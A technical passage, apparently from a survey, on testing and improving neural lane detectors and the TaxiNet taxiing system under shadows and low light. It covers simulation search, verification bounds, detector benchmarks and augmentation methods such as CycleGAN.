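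*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied the toolkit to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. TaxiNet is relevant to cars because its network is a direct estimator. The network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and outputs the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading error, which a hand-written controller uses to steer.

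The simulated aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and had to stay there until the end of the 30-second run. With e(t) as the distance from the centreline in metres, the usual way to score such a requirement is

ρ = 1.5 − max |e(t)|, for t from 10 to 30 seconds

A positive ρ means that the aircraft met the requirement, and its size shows the margin. If the largest distance after 10 seconds is 1.1 metres, ρ is 0.4. If it is 4 metres, ρ is −2.5. A search needs a graded score like this because a pass or fail result doesn't show whether a change in light made performance slightly worse.

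Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 random combinations of time of day (from 6 am to 6 pm), clouds, rain and starting position. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. These rates depend on the chosen ranges, which included some very awkward starting positions, so they are not estimates of how often TaxiNet would fail in normal use.

Fremont and colleagues plotted ρ against each variable and found that TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also did badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, although the runway was bright and easy to see, and did better at that hour under dark clouds.

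The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the image shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon, and that clouds made the shadow fainter. To test whether the shadow caused the failures, they reran the simulation under a clear sky, once with shadows and once with them switched off. Without shadows, the irregular afternoon failures disappeared. This comparison, which is impossible on a real runway, is the clearest evidence from any of these studies that a shadow alone caused a steering failure. A car's own shadow can also fall on the lane ahead.

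In a second substitution, Fremont and colleagues replaced the network's outputs with the true distance and heading and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the fault was in the network's outputs, not in the controller.

They also retrained the network from scratch on the same number of images, this time drawn from the whole range of positions, times and weather. It met the requirement in 82% of runs, and its performance no longer depended on the time of day. When they chose the training scenes with a Halton sampler, which spreads samples more evenly than random choice, the result was 83%. The share of runs in which the aircraft left the runway fell from 3.9% to 0.6%. They judged that even their best version, which met the requirement in 86% of runs, was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

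A Halton sampler suits a first survey of sun angles because it leaves few gaps, while cross-entropy sampling is better at finding more failures of a kind the survey has revealed. Cross-entropy sampling draws a batch of scenes, keeps the worst, makes similar scenes more likely in the next batch, and repeats. In about 1,200 runs on a retrained TaxiNet, it moved 79% of the sampling probability to one 200-metre stretch of runway, which includes the intersection where another runway hid the markings. Because this method favours scenes likely to cause failures, a team cannot use its share of failed runs as a failure rate.

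### Proving how much error the steering can tolerate

Search can find failures but cannot show that there are none. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) instead works out which perception errors the rest of the system can tolerate, then measures how often the network's errors stay within those limits.

Their lane-keeping example uses the lane-line detector LaneNet in the simulator Gazebo, with varied roads and lighting. The controller sets the front-wheel angle from the estimated heading error ψ and the estimated distance d between the front axle and the lane centre:

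wheel angle = ψ + arctan(K·d / v)

Here v is the speed and K is a constant that sets how sharply the car returns to the centre. The errors ψ and d are each positive when the car has to steer in the positive direction to correct them.

A simple bound follows from this formula on a straight road. Suppose the network's distance is wrong by at most E_d and its heading by at most E_ψ. The front wheels then still point back towards the centre whenever the car's true distance from it is greater than

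E_d + (v/K) · tan E_ψ

This is therefore the farthest that the errors can hold the car from the centre, as long as the steering does not reach its limit and the time steps are short. The second section described a shadow that shifts the estimated centre by 0.4 metres and turns the estimated lane direction by 1.5 degrees. At 20 metres per second with K = 2 per second, the bound is 0.4 + 10 · tan 1.5° = 0.66 metres, and the car stays within its 0.85 metres of spare room. If the controller uses K = 1 instead, the same perception error gives a bound of 0.92 metres, and the car could cross the line.

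The method of Hsieh and colleagues is more general and has four steps:

1. They run the network on many simulated images and compare its outputs with the true distance and heading. For each range of car positions, they fit a linear function that predicts the network's typical output, including any consistent bias.
2. Around each typical output, they compute the largest set of outputs that cannot lead to a violation of the safety requirement.
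3. A program checker, CBMC, verifies the controller with this set in place of the network. It considers every output in the set, so the proof covers all of them.
4. They measure how often the real network's output falls inside the set.

The network's outputs matched the sets more than 90% of the time in some conditions, but the match was poor in other parts of the range of car positions. A team could repeat the last step for each lighting condition and allow automatic steering only where the match is good enough.

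The proof applies to the set of outputs, and its link to the real network is only statistical. If 90% of outputs fall inside the set and the system runs at 10 cycles a second, one output per second falls outside it on average. But in a long shadow the outputs could stay outside it for several seconds, which the proof does not cover. Hsieh and colleagues also assume that the lighting stays constant during a run, which excludes a car entering a tunnel or passing in and out of tree shade.

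### A test plan

A team testing lane centring could use its own logs to rebuild 20 stretches of road in simulation, with the rails, posts and trees in their measured positions. The following ranges cover most of the causes described in the second section.

| Variable | Range |
|---|---|
| Height of the sun | From 6 degrees below the horizon to 60 above, with half the samples between 0 and 20 |
| Direction of the sun relative to the road | All directions, including directly ahead and directly behind |
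| Sky | Clear or overcast |
| Lamps at night | Low beam or main beam, with and without streetlights and oncoming cars |
| Road surface | Dry or wet |
| Car's starting position | Lane centre, and 0.3 metres to either side |

The team should first pass the simulated images through a model of the car's real camera, including its noise and auto-exposure, because these are two of the main causes of failure. The team should also run the network on simulated overcast midday scenes and compare its scores with those on similar real images. If the simulated scores are much lower, as they were for the CULane detector, the team should fix the simulator or rely only on the differences in score between lighting conditions.

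For the daytime survey, a Halton sampler can choose 60 combinations of sun height and direction. Testing each combination on 20 stretches of road from three starting positions takes 3,600 runs under a clear sky. At 20 seconds each, the runs total 20 hours of simulated driving, which a few computers can finish overnight. Repeating them under an overcast sky provides the comparison without shadows. Each run should start at full speed well before the first shadow, and the team should record the same measurements as in the log replays. Cross-entropy sampling can then test conditions close to those that produced the worst results.

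*Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (Beck, Huff and Chakraborty, 2024) describes three ways to run such tests, all with openpilot and CARLA. In the simplest, the simulated car follows a fixed path whatever the network outputs, so the network receives the same views in every kind of light and any change in its output comes from the light. In the second, openpilot steers the simulated car. In the third, openpilot steers a real Toyota RAV4 on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The real car's measured speed and steering angle control the movement of the simulated car.

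Beck and colleagues tested a car's ability to follow and stop behind another car at night, at sunset and in sun glare, but they did not test lane keeping. Their set-up would suit lane-keeping tests because the dynamometer allows the front wheels to steer. A team could use the fixed path for the full survey and the simulated car for the settings with the largest errors. The real car is worth the cost for the few worst settings because it includes the true delay between command and response.

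For each failure, the team should repeat the run twice, once with shadows switched off and once with the car's true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. If the failure disappears in both runs, shadows caused the network's error. If it remains with the true values, the fault is in the controller or the simulator. For a network that outputs a path, the team can substitute a path along the true lane centre.

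Finally, the team should check the ten worst daytime settings on the real road. The formula for the sun's elevation in the third section, combined with the one for its direction, gives the dates and times when the sun reaches the simulated position. A human driver can then record the same stretch at one of those times and again under an overcast sky. If the real and simulated shadows shift the network's estimate in the same direction and by a similar distance, the team has good reason to trust the simulator for that kind of shadow.

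## Choosing a network architecture

If tests show that a network makes errors because of shadow or darkness, a different architecture may help. Where the paint is invisible, a network has to infer the line from other clues, such as its visible parts, the other lines, earlier frames, or the fact that lane lines are smooth. Architectures differ in which of these clues they can use. The same clues can also lead a network to mistake a shadow for a lane line, because shadows along the road are often long, smooth and parallel to the lane.

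### Passing information along the image

An ordinary convolutional layer updates each position in the image from its near neighbours, so information about a line travels only a short way per layer. SCNN, the segmentation network that Pan and colleagues published with the CULane dataset, has a special layer that carries it across the whole image:

1. Ordinary layers shrink the image to a grid, for example from 800 × 288 pixels to 100 × 36 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, its features, that describe that part of the image.
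2. The special layer leaves the top row of cells unchanged.
3. For each cell in the second row, a filter combines the features of the nine nearest cells in the row above, sets negative results to zero and adds the rest to the cell.
4. The layer updates the third row from the new second row, and so on to the bottom.
5. It then repeats the process from bottom to top, left to right and right to left, with a separate filter for each direction.

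With K as the filter, the downward pass is

new row j = row j + max(0, K ∗ new row j−1)

Each row receives information from all the rows before it, so visible paint near the car can strengthen the evidence for the line in a shaded stretch farther ahead. The signal may fade, though. If each step passed on 80% of it, about a third would remain after five shaded rows and 4% after 15. The layer can also strengthen the response to the edge of a guard rail's shadow, which is as long and thin as a lane line.

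He and colleagues think SCNN could be faster, and describe RESA as a further development of it. RESA updates all rows at once, first from neighbouring rows and then from more distant ones, so information can spread across 36 rows in six rounds.

The evidence that message passing helps in bad light is weak. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026) reports results for RESA, which uses message passing, and ERFNet, a segmentation network that doesn't. On CULane, RESA had an F1 score of 67.6% at night and 72.6% in shadow, while ERFNet had 68.1% and 74.5%. Message passing wasn't enough to put RESA ahead, but the two networks have different backbones (the layers that extract features from the image), so these results don't show that it is useless.

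### Anchors and global attention

LaneATT, the anchor-based detector from *Keep your Eyes on the Lane*, collects the features along each candidate line, or anchor, so three visible dashes can provide evidence for a line even if shadow hides everything between them. It then uses attention to add a weighted mixture of the features from all the other anchors. If the right line is in shadow, the network can still estimate its rough position from the left one, because lane lines are parallel and lanes have similar widths.

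CLRNet applies attention to the whole image. *GFSR* (2026), which builds on it, describes the process. The network learns the starting point and angle of each anchor in training. It first places the lines using coarse features that cover large parts of the scene, then corrects them in two further stages using finer ones. At each stage, it compares the features along an anchor with every part of a reduced image, and converts the similarity scores s into weights:

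weight of part j = exp(s_j) / sum of exp(s_k) over all parts k

If the scores for three parts of the image are 3, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 84%, 11% and 4%. A distant but relevant clue, such as a clearly visible stretch of kerb, can therefore get most of the weight. Laneformer applies attention along the rows and columns of the image.

Learned anchors may suit only the roads in the training set. *DiffusionLane* (2025) therefore starts from random anchors and trains the network to move them onto the lane lines in two steps. In one test, detectors with the same ResNet-18 backbone were trained on simulated images and tested on real highway images. DiffusionLane had a point accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 87.9% for CLRNet, and 26% of its detected lines were false, compared with 32% for CLRNet. These results support the idea that learned anchors transfer poorly, although DiffusionLane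 also changed other parts of the network. The test did not separate the images by lighting.

### Keypoints

GANet, a keypoint network, groups points by the estimated start of their lane line, so it can join the visible parts of a line on either side of a shadow without detecting any points in between. But each point depends heavily on the image around it, so a bright strip between two shadows can produce a row of convincing false points with the same estimated start.

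The placement of the training points also affects accuracy. *PoseDriver* (2026) compared three ways of choosing the 24 training points per line for one keypoint network. The F1 score on CULane was 73.2% with random points, 76.9% with points at fixed vertical intervals, and 78.5% with evenly spaced points that included both ends of the line. A point in the middle of a line looks much like its neighbours, so a regular pattern makes it easier for the network to learn where the points belong. A larger version scored 76.5% at night. It scored 58.3% on roads without visible lines, compared with 57.3% for CLRerNet, an older anchor-based detector, but 71.8% in dazzling light, compared with CLRerNet's 75.2%.

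### Row-wise and curve outputs

UFLD, a row-wise detector, uses features from the whole image to place the line in each row. Nothing in this output prevents the line from jumping sideways between rows, so UFLD adds a training penalty. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ as the line's positions in three successive rows, the penalty is

|(x₁ − x₂) − (x₂ − x₃)|

Positions of 100, 110 and 120 have no penalty, while 100, 140 and 120 have a penalty of 60. The penalty teaches the network to continue a line straight through a short shadow.

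BezierLaneNet goes further and outputs only the four control points of a smooth curve, P₀ to P₃:

B(t) = (1−t)³P₀ + 3(1−t)²t·P₁ + 3(1−t)t²·P₂ + t³P₃, for t from 0 to 1

Such a curve fills gaps automatically, but a local error spreads along all of it. If a shadow makes the network place control point P₂ 20 pixels too far to one side, the line moves by 8.9 pixels two thirds of the way along and by 4.4 pixels one third of the way along. A false edge in the distance can therefore shift the part of the line beside the car, which determines the offset. BSNet uses B-splines, smooth curves in which each control point affects only a nearby stretch, so an error spreads less far.

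### Seven detectors in shadow

LanEvil++, the simulated benchmark from the previous section, compares seven detectors trained on the same images. Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 backbone for six of them and the older VGG-16 for SCNN. The table shows each detector's average scores, in percent, on scenes with and without shadows.

| Detector | Point accuracy without shadow | With shadow | Drop | F1 without shadow | With shadow | Drop | Share of F1 lost |
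|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laneformer | 93.41 | 86.20 | 7.21 | 90.24 | 76.44 | 13.80 | 15% |
| CLRNet | 91.22 | 84.95 | 6.27 | 88.02 | 74.35 | 13.67 | 16% |
| GANet | 93.02 | 83.44 | 9.58 | 89.33 | 73.50 | 15.83 | 18% |
| LaneATT | 86.07 | 79.48 | 6.59 | 60.35 | 48.23 | 12.12 | 20% |
| BezierLaneNet | 78.32 | 68.79 | 9.54 | 50.93 | 41.41 | 9.52 | 19% |
| SCNN | 70.33 | 65.38 | 4.95 | 49.42 | 34.92 | 14.50 | 29% |
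| UFLD | 74.01 | 67.73 | 6.27 | 36.32 | 26.18 | 10.13 | 28% |

SCNN has the smallest drop in point accuracy but the largest relative drop in F1 score. One reason may be the 85% threshold in this version of F1. If a line has 50 labelled points, it counts as detected with 43 correct points (86%) but not with 42 (84%). Losing that one point lowers the line's point accuracy by only 2 percentage points, but the whole line then counts as missed in F1. False lines may also contribute, since they affect only F1.

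Other measures rank different networks first. BezierLaneNet loses the fewest F1 points in shadow, and Laneformer loses the smallest share of its F1 score. UFLD has the smallest relative growth in its shortfall from 100%, which rises by a factor of 1.2, from 63.7 to 73.8 points, while Laneformer's rises by a factor of 2.4, from 9.8 to 23.6. Yet Laneformer detects lanes far better than UFLD in shadow, and GANet, which has the largest drop both in points and as a share, does better in shadow than SCNN does without shadow.

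A team should report each network's score for finding lanes in bad light, along with how far that score drops from good light to bad. The drop shows how much of the network's failure in bad light is due to the lighting. A network with a low score in bad light and a small drop also performs poorly in good light.

The table is weaker evidence about the architectures themselves. GANet scores 29 F1 points higher than LaneATT even without shadows, whereas *PoseDriver* reports a gap of only 3.7 points between their ResNet-18 versions on CULane. The much larger gap in the table suggests that training suited some of the seven detectors much better than others. Attention cannot by itself explain the large gap between LaneATT and CLRNet, because both use it.

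### The best current scores in bad light

*SAMIRO* (2025) has the highest night score on CULane among these recent papers. It trains existing detectors with an added term that uses a pretrained network as a guide. The table compares the best F1 scores (in percent) from the 2025 and 2026 papers with the scores those papers list for earlier detectors.

| CULane subset | Best recent result | Best earlier result |
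|---|---|---|
| Night | 77.07 (CLRerNet trained with *SAMIRO*) | 76.92 (CLRerNet) |
| Shadow | 84.21 (*GFSR*) | 84.37 (RCLane) |
| Dazzling light | 75.99 (*GFSR*) | 76.65 (BSNet) |

Progress on these subsets has almost stopped. The best detectors score about 94% in normal scenes, but around 17 points lower at night, 10 lower in shadow and 18 lower in dazzling light. The differences within each row are too small to matter. The night subset has about 7,040 images, 20.3% of the test set. Even if these were independent, a score of 77% would have a 95% interval of ±1 point. With the grouping assumed earlier (20 similar images with a correlation of 0.3), the interval would be ±2.5 points. The interval for shadow is wider.

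Three-dimensional (3D) detectors output lane lines in metres, including their height, so they don't need to assume flat ground. Most published comparisons use OpenLane, which has a night subset. The table combines results from *ReManNet* (2026) and *HSDF-Lane* (2026), all with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| 3D detector | F1 overall | F1 at night | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReManNet* | 65.7 | 65.3 | 0.4 |
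| GLane3D | 63.9 | 60.2 | 3.7 |
| *HSDF-Lane*, larger version | 66.9 | 59.6 | 7.3 |
| SparseLaneSTP | 66.1 | 58.3 | 7.8 |
| LATR | 61.9 | 55.4 | 6.5 |

The best detector overall ranks only third at night, so a team that chooses by overall score could pick the wrong one for night driving. ReManNet builds on Anchor3DLane, an older detector that scored 54.7% at night with the same backbone. It adds a summary of how features vary together across the scene and a training loss that compares whole lines instead of separate points. Both additions use information from beyond the hidden stretch of a lane, which may explain the 10.6-point gain at night, though the overall score also rose by 8.2 points.

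These scores are a poor guide to steering accuracy, because a line counts as correct if at least 75% of its points lie within 1.5 metres of the true line, while the car in the earlier examples has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side. The average sideways error within 40 metres of the car is more useful. It is about 0.19 metres for both ReManNet and the larger HSDF-Lane, but this figure covers all conditions together.

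### Backbone depth

Each 3 × 3 convolution extends the image area that informs a cell by one cell in every direction. If a cell covers eight pixels, ten such layers extend that area by 80 pixels in every direction. A deeper backbone can therefore relate a hidden stretch of road to more distant parts, and it can learn more complex patterns. Zhang and colleagues report that deeper backbones tended to be more accurate and more robust on LanEvil++.

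On CULane, adding layers improves night scores only slightly. According to *GFSR*, CLRNet scores 75.1% at night with an 18-layer ResNet, 75.0% with 34 layers and 75.5% with 101. From 18 to 101 layers, its score in shadow rises from 79.7% to 82.3%, but its score in dazzling light falls from 73.7% to 72.5%. LaneATT gains 2.1 points at night between 18 and 34 layers, but only another 0.1 with 122. Both networks already collect information from the whole image in other ways, so they may benefit less from extra layers. Good daytime results are also a poor guide to performance at night. Of the six networks tested in Québec, the one that did best by day did worst at night.

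Much larger and newer backbones can make a bigger difference. On OpenLane, *PoseDriver* raised its night score from 59.6% to 69.2% by replacing a backbone in a network of 10.5 million parameters with one that brought the total to about 220 million. The overall score rose slightly more, from 60.6% to 71.5%, so the larger network was better in general and had no special advantage in the dark. (These scores measure overlap in the image and are not comparable with those of the 3D detectors.)

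Pretraining on a wide range of images may matter more than depth when the test images are unlike the training images. *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (2026) built a lane detector on DINOv2, a large pretrained image network whose weights were left unchanged during lane training. When the researchers trained the detector on their own dataset and tested it on TuSimple, its point accuracy was 75.2%, against 52.8% for CLRerNet with the same training routine. With the datasets swapped, it scored 82.8% against 65.0%. CLRerNet was one point better when the training and test images both came from TuSimple.

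An advantage of 18 to 22 points on unfamiliar roads is large. It might carry over to night driving, because darkness also makes images unfamiliar, but the researchers did not publish separate scores for night. Their detector is also far too slow for lane centring. It processes 1.59 images per second, so at 90 km/h the car would travel almost 16 metres between estimates.

### Memory across frames

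A lane line that is invisible in one frame may have been clear a moment earlier. *Robust Lane Detection from Continuous Driving Scenes Using Deep Neural Networks* (Zou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes a network that takes in the current frame and the four before it. Convolutional layers reduce each frame to a grid of features, and a memory layer called a ConvLSTM processes the grids in order. A decoder then turns the result into a lane mask for the current frame.

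The memory C is a grid too. At each frame, the network updates it with

C_t = f·C_{t−1} + i·(new evidence)

The network computes the two gates, f and i, from the current frame and its memory, and each gate takes a value between 0 and 1 at each position. The network can learn to set i near 0 and f near 1 in a shadow, so that it keeps the old evidence for the line. If f stays at 0.9, 66% of the old evidence is left after four frames.

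A five-frame memory can bridge only short gaps. At 20 frames a second, it spans 0.2 seconds, or 5 metres at 90 km/h. The lamp post's shadow in the second section was 57 metres long and took 2.3 seconds to pass. Remembering the lane line for that long requires an accurate record of the car's movement. If the recorded direction of travel is wrong by 0.2 degrees, the remembered line is 20 centimetres out of place after 57 metres. A false line may also stay in memory after the car has passed the shadow that produced it.

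More recent detectors track lines much better. *SIGMA-Lane* (2026) updates a memory from frame to frame and prevents hidden regions from overwriting it. On OpenLane-V, a video version of OpenLane, its F1 score is 0.84, against 0.64 for the ConvLSTM network. The share of lines that flicker, meaning they are detected in only one of two consecutive frames, falls from 5.8% to 1.8%. But SIGMA-Lane still misses 16% of lines in both frames, compared with 28% for the ConvLSTM network. Memory seems to prevent brief losses more easily than long ones, although the two networks differ in much more than their memory.

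There is no good evidence yet that memory of past frames improves lane detection at night. *SparseLaneSTP* (2026) uses attention over past frames, along each line, and between parallel lines. It scores 58.3% on OpenLane's night scenes, slightly below the 59.6% of HSDF-Lane, a larger network that uses single frames. Past frames from the same unlit road are dark too, so they may add little where the headlights have never reached. They should help more with passing shadows, but OpenLane has no shadow subset. A team can test this on its own replay clips by comparing detection accuracy in shadows that last less time than the network's memory covers with accuracy in shadows that last longer.

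### Vision-language models

Vision-language models can use general knowledge about roads, such as the fact that a fence casts striped shadows. Shadow hurt their written answers less than any other disturbance in LanEvil++, but the answers were a poor test of lane geometry. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to grade them, and only one of the six kinds of question was about recognising lanes. The others covered topics such as the weather and the behaviour of other vehicles.

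A driving test was much less favourable. A model car that drove with the help of vision-language models completed 23 of 40 runs when there were no disturbances, but only 4 of 40 when there were shadows or imitation road damage. Like the robot's results in the previous section, these results combine the two kinds of disturbance.

### Gains with equal backbones and training images

Detectors with the same backbone can still differ widely. The table shows F1 scores on CULane for versions with a ResNet-34.

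| Detector | Normal | Night | Shadow | Dazzling light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFLD | 90.70 | 66.70 | 69.30 | 59.50 |
| LaneATT | 92.14 | 70.72 | 78.15 | 66.47 |
| GANet | 93.73 | 73.67 | 79.49 | 71.64 |
| BSNet | 93.75 | 75.28 | 79.55 | 76.65 |
| CLRNet | 93.49 | 75.02 | 79.92 | 74.57 |
| CLRerNet | 93.93 | 76.53 | 83.16 | 73.88 |
| *GFSR* | 94.09 | 75.95 | 81.80 | 73.63 |

Scores in normal conditions span only 3.4 points, but scores at night span 10 and scores in dazzling light span 17. CLRNet is therefore a real improvement over UFLD and LaneATT that a deeper backbone cannot explain. Part of the improvement may come from training, because the researchers used different losses, schedules and image augmentation.

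CLRerNet mainly changes how CLRNet is trained. It uses the overlap between whole lines to assign labels to anchors, which makes its confidence scores more reliable. Across the four backbones that both detectors used, CLRerNet gained an average of 1.0 point at night and 2.0 in shadow, but nothing in dazzling light. CLRerNet also removed near-duplicate frames from the training set, so even this comparison is not perfectly equal.

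*GFSR* follows CLRerNet's training closely but adds one module that estimates how accurately each line fits and another that corrects the line point by point. Averaged over the same five backbones, its overall F1 score is 0.25 points higher than CLRerNet's, but its score is 0.1 points lower at night, 0.2 lower in shadow and 0.4 lower in dazzling light. The 1.58-point gain in dazzling light that the paper highlights occurs with only one of the five backbones. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026) retrained two existing detectors with and without its additions, and the additions raised overall F1 by only 0.14 and 0.17 points.

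Gains this small are no larger than the differences between published results for the same detector. For CLRerNet with a DLA-34 backbone, *GFSR* lists 76.5% at night and 83.7% in shadow, while *PoseDriver* lists 76.9% and 84.4%. For the ResNet-34 version, *DiffusionLane* lists 76.0% at night, compared with 76.5% elsewhere.

A component's effect can also depend on the backbone. *PoseDriver* tested a feature pyramid, which combines coarse and fine features, in networks that detected lanes, people, animals and cars together. With other settings equal, the pyramid raised the night score on OpenLane by 7.1 points with one backbone and 4.2 with another, but lowered it by 1.7 with Swin-L. Swin-L uses attention throughout and had the highest score without the pyramid.

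A team choosing between two detectors should train both with the team's own backbone, images and augmentation, and repeat each run at least three times with different random starting values. If the difference in night scores is no larger than the spread between repeated runs, the faster or simpler detector is the better choice.

Changing how a network is trained often helps more than adding new modules. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* used a different training method to raise the night scores of three existing segmentation networks by 2.2 to 2.8 points. Their shadow scores changed by between −0.9 and +3.7 points. With *SAMIRO*, RESA gained 2.5 points in shadow, but CLRNet with a ResNet-50 lost 1.0.

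Different training images can have a far larger effect, as the experiment with generated night scenes in the third section showed.

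## Choosing training data and augmentation

Better training images don't slow the car's computer, because the network stays the same size. Training on more of the night images a team already has takes the least work. Altering or generating images takes more, and adapting the network to unlabelled driving footage is the hardest and riskiest option. Any of these changes can make the network worse in daylight. Some studies test on images from the same generator or simulator as the training images, which makes a method look better than it is.

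### Using more real night images

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Lane Detection in Low-light Conditions Using an Efficient Data Enhancement*, report that only 14% of CULane's training images show night scenes. That is about 12,400 of 88,880 images. If night images make up a share p of the training set and the team wants the network to see a share q, it should draw each night image more often than each other image by a factor of

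w = q·(1 − p) / (p·(1 − q))

Raising the share of night images from 14% to 30% requires w = 2.6. Over the same number of training steps, the network trains on 19% fewer of the other images. Reaching 30% with new images instead would take about 20,300 more labelled night images. Repetition is much cheaper, but it adds no new roads, and the network may memorise the few roads in the existing night images.

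Two experiments support using a more balanced training set. Retraining TaxiNet on more varied images removed its dependence on the time of day. Zhao and colleagues trained CLRNet separately on 3,500 and 21,000 normal images. The larger set raised its F1 score in normal scenes from 83.0% to 87.3%, but lowered it on generated night scenes from 70.1% to 62.7%. Adding more daytime images can therefore make a network worse at night. But balance alone may not be enough, because Martinez and colleagues' network still tended to make larger errors at night after training on all hours evenly.

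Even a few real images can help a lot. Zhang and colleagues trained LaneATT on the simulated LanEvil++ images, then on 100 real ones. The table shows LaneATT's F1 scores in percent on real test images.

| Test set | Simulated images only | Plus 100 real images | Full real training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 91.56 | 94.23 | 96.77 |
| CULane | 69.32 | 73.98 | 76.68 |
| LLAMAS | 89.15 | 92.58 | 93.74 |

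Training on the 100 images closed between half and three quarters of the gap. The scores aren't broken down by lighting, but they suggest that a few hundred labelled night frames from the car's own camera are a good first addition to the training data.

### Changing brightness and drawing shadows

Augmentation changes training images at random while keeping their labels. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) describes simple augmentations for a network that outputs steering commands. It adds a random number between −100 and 100 to every pixel value and clips the results to between 0 and 255. It also draws four random four-sided shadows in the lower half of the image, with a darkness coefficient of 0.65.

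To simulate dim light, a team should multiply the pixel values by a factor below one, then add noise to match the lower light. Suppose asphalt has a pixel value of 60 and paint 120. Halving the light reduces both values by the same factor, so the difference between them shrinks. Subtracting 40 from each value instead gives 20 and 80. The difference is still 60, and the paint is now four times as bright as the asphalt instead of twice, which in this respect makes the lane marking easier to detect than in the original image.

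Drawn shadows also need to be realistically dark. In the second section's example, the shaded road received an eighth as much light as the unshaded road. Pixel values in ordinary image files are roughly proportional to the light raised to the power of 1/2.2, so a drawn shadow that dark should reduce each pixel to about 39% of its original value.

*Dynamic Data Augmentation Based on Imitating Real Scene for Lane Line Detection* (2023) tested three drawn effects on CULane, each applied to a random share of the training images:

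- Dark, semi-transparent shapes near the sides of the road (40% of images) imitate the shadows of trees and buildings. They are smaller farther up the image, and the software skips images that already contain a lot of shadow.
- Bright ellipses near the far end of the road (30%) imitate glare and reflections. They fade from the centre outwards.
- Coloured boxes (20%) imitate vehicles that hide the lane lines.

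The table shows the F1 scores of one detector with a ResNet-18 backbone. RandAugment applies standard image changes at random, and RGB-ALTM adjusts colour and local brightness to make lane lines clearer.

| Augmentation | Normal | Night | Shadow | Dazzling light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.1 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 69.8 |
| All three drawn effects | 91.5 | 69.4 | 73.4 | 69.8 |
| RandAugment | 91.1 | 69.4 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
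| RGB-ALTM | 91.3 | 70.1 | 71.5 | 68.6 |

The test images are real, and the drawn effects did not lower the score in normal scenes. But the shadow subset is so small that the 1.6-point gain there is within sampling error, and the separate tests make it hard to attribute the gain to the drawn shadows. Used alone, the drawn shadows raised the shadow score by only 0.1 points, while the coloured boxes raised it by 0.6. Each effect alone improved the night score by 0.5 to 1.5 points, yet all three together lowered it by 0.1. Differences between training runs could explain this pattern.

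The researchers blame missing labels for the lack of progress at night, because the network sometimes found real lines that the annotators had left out. They show example images of this but don't report how many times it happened.

Random dark patches may also be the wrong shape. They train the network to continue a lane line through shade, but the most dangerous shadows are long, narrow and parallel to the lane. A team could add dark strips of this shape to the training images, along with bright strips between two dark ones, and leave the labels unchanged. Training would then penalize the network whenever it mistook a strip for a lane line.

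Other evidence for augmentation is only mildly encouraging. *Random Shadows and Highlights* (2021) reports that adding artificial shadows and highlights to training images made an object detector about 10% more robust to lighting changes without reducing its standard accuracy, but the lighting changes used in testing were also artificial. In *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection*, Lian, Huynh and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier work that generic augmentation often isn't enough for lane detection. Their own experiments used a camera pointed towards the car's wheels and left out night images.

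### Turning day into night with CycleGAN

A team can also convert labelled daytime images into night images and reuse the labels, as long as the conversion doesn't move the lane lines. CycleGAN learns such a conversion from separate sets of day and night images, which don't have to show the same places.

It trains four networks together. Generator G turns day into night, and generator F turns night into day. Two discriminators, one for day and one for night, estimate the probability that an image is real. For a day image x, a night image y and the night discriminator D, the adversarial loss is

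L_adv = mean of log D(y) + mean of log(1 − D(G(x)))

Training adjusts D to raise this value and G to lower it. If D assigns a generated image a 10% chance of being real, the second term is log 0.9 = −0.11. If G improves until D assigns the generated image an 80% chance, the term falls to log 0.2 = −1.61.

With this loss alone, G could turn every day image into some convincing night street with its lane lines in the wrong places. The cycle-consistency loss therefore compares each image with the result of converting it to the other kind and back:

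L_cyc = mean of |F(G(x)) − x| + mean of |G(F(y)) − y|

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute pixel differences. If G erases a lane line, F has trouble restoring it, and the loss rises. The full loss is the sum of the adversarial losses for both directions and λ·L_cyc, where λ sets the weight of the cycle-consistency loss. Minimizing this loss doesn't guarantee correct labels. If G moved every line ten pixels to the left and F moved it back, the cycle-consistency loss would be zero. A team should check the labels by drawing them over a sample of the generated images.

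Liu and colleagues used this approach in 2020. They selected 3,200 images in good light and 3,200 in low light, and used three quarters of them to train the generators. Standard CycleGAN worked on images resized to 256 × 256 pixels, which squeezes CULane's 1,640 × 590 images far more in width than in height. Their version, SIM-CycleGAN, kept the proportions by recording the image's size at each shrinking step and restoring it afterwards. They then converted 13,000 images to low light, added them to CULane's training set and trained the segmentation network ERFNet on the enlarged set.

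| CULane subset | ERFNet | With CycleGAN images | With SIM-CycleGAN images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (F1) | 91.5 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| Night (F1) | 67.1 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Shadow (F1) | 71.3 | 73.1 | 76.2 |
| Dazzling light (F1) | 66.0 | 67.5 | 66.4 |
| Crossroads (number of false lines) | 2,199 | 2,402 | 2,346 |

These gains are on real test images, and performance in normal scenes did not drop. Liu and colleagues' own test of different amounts of generated images casts doubt on the gain in shadow, which looks twice as large as the one at night. The ratio in the table below is the number of generated low-light images for each real one.

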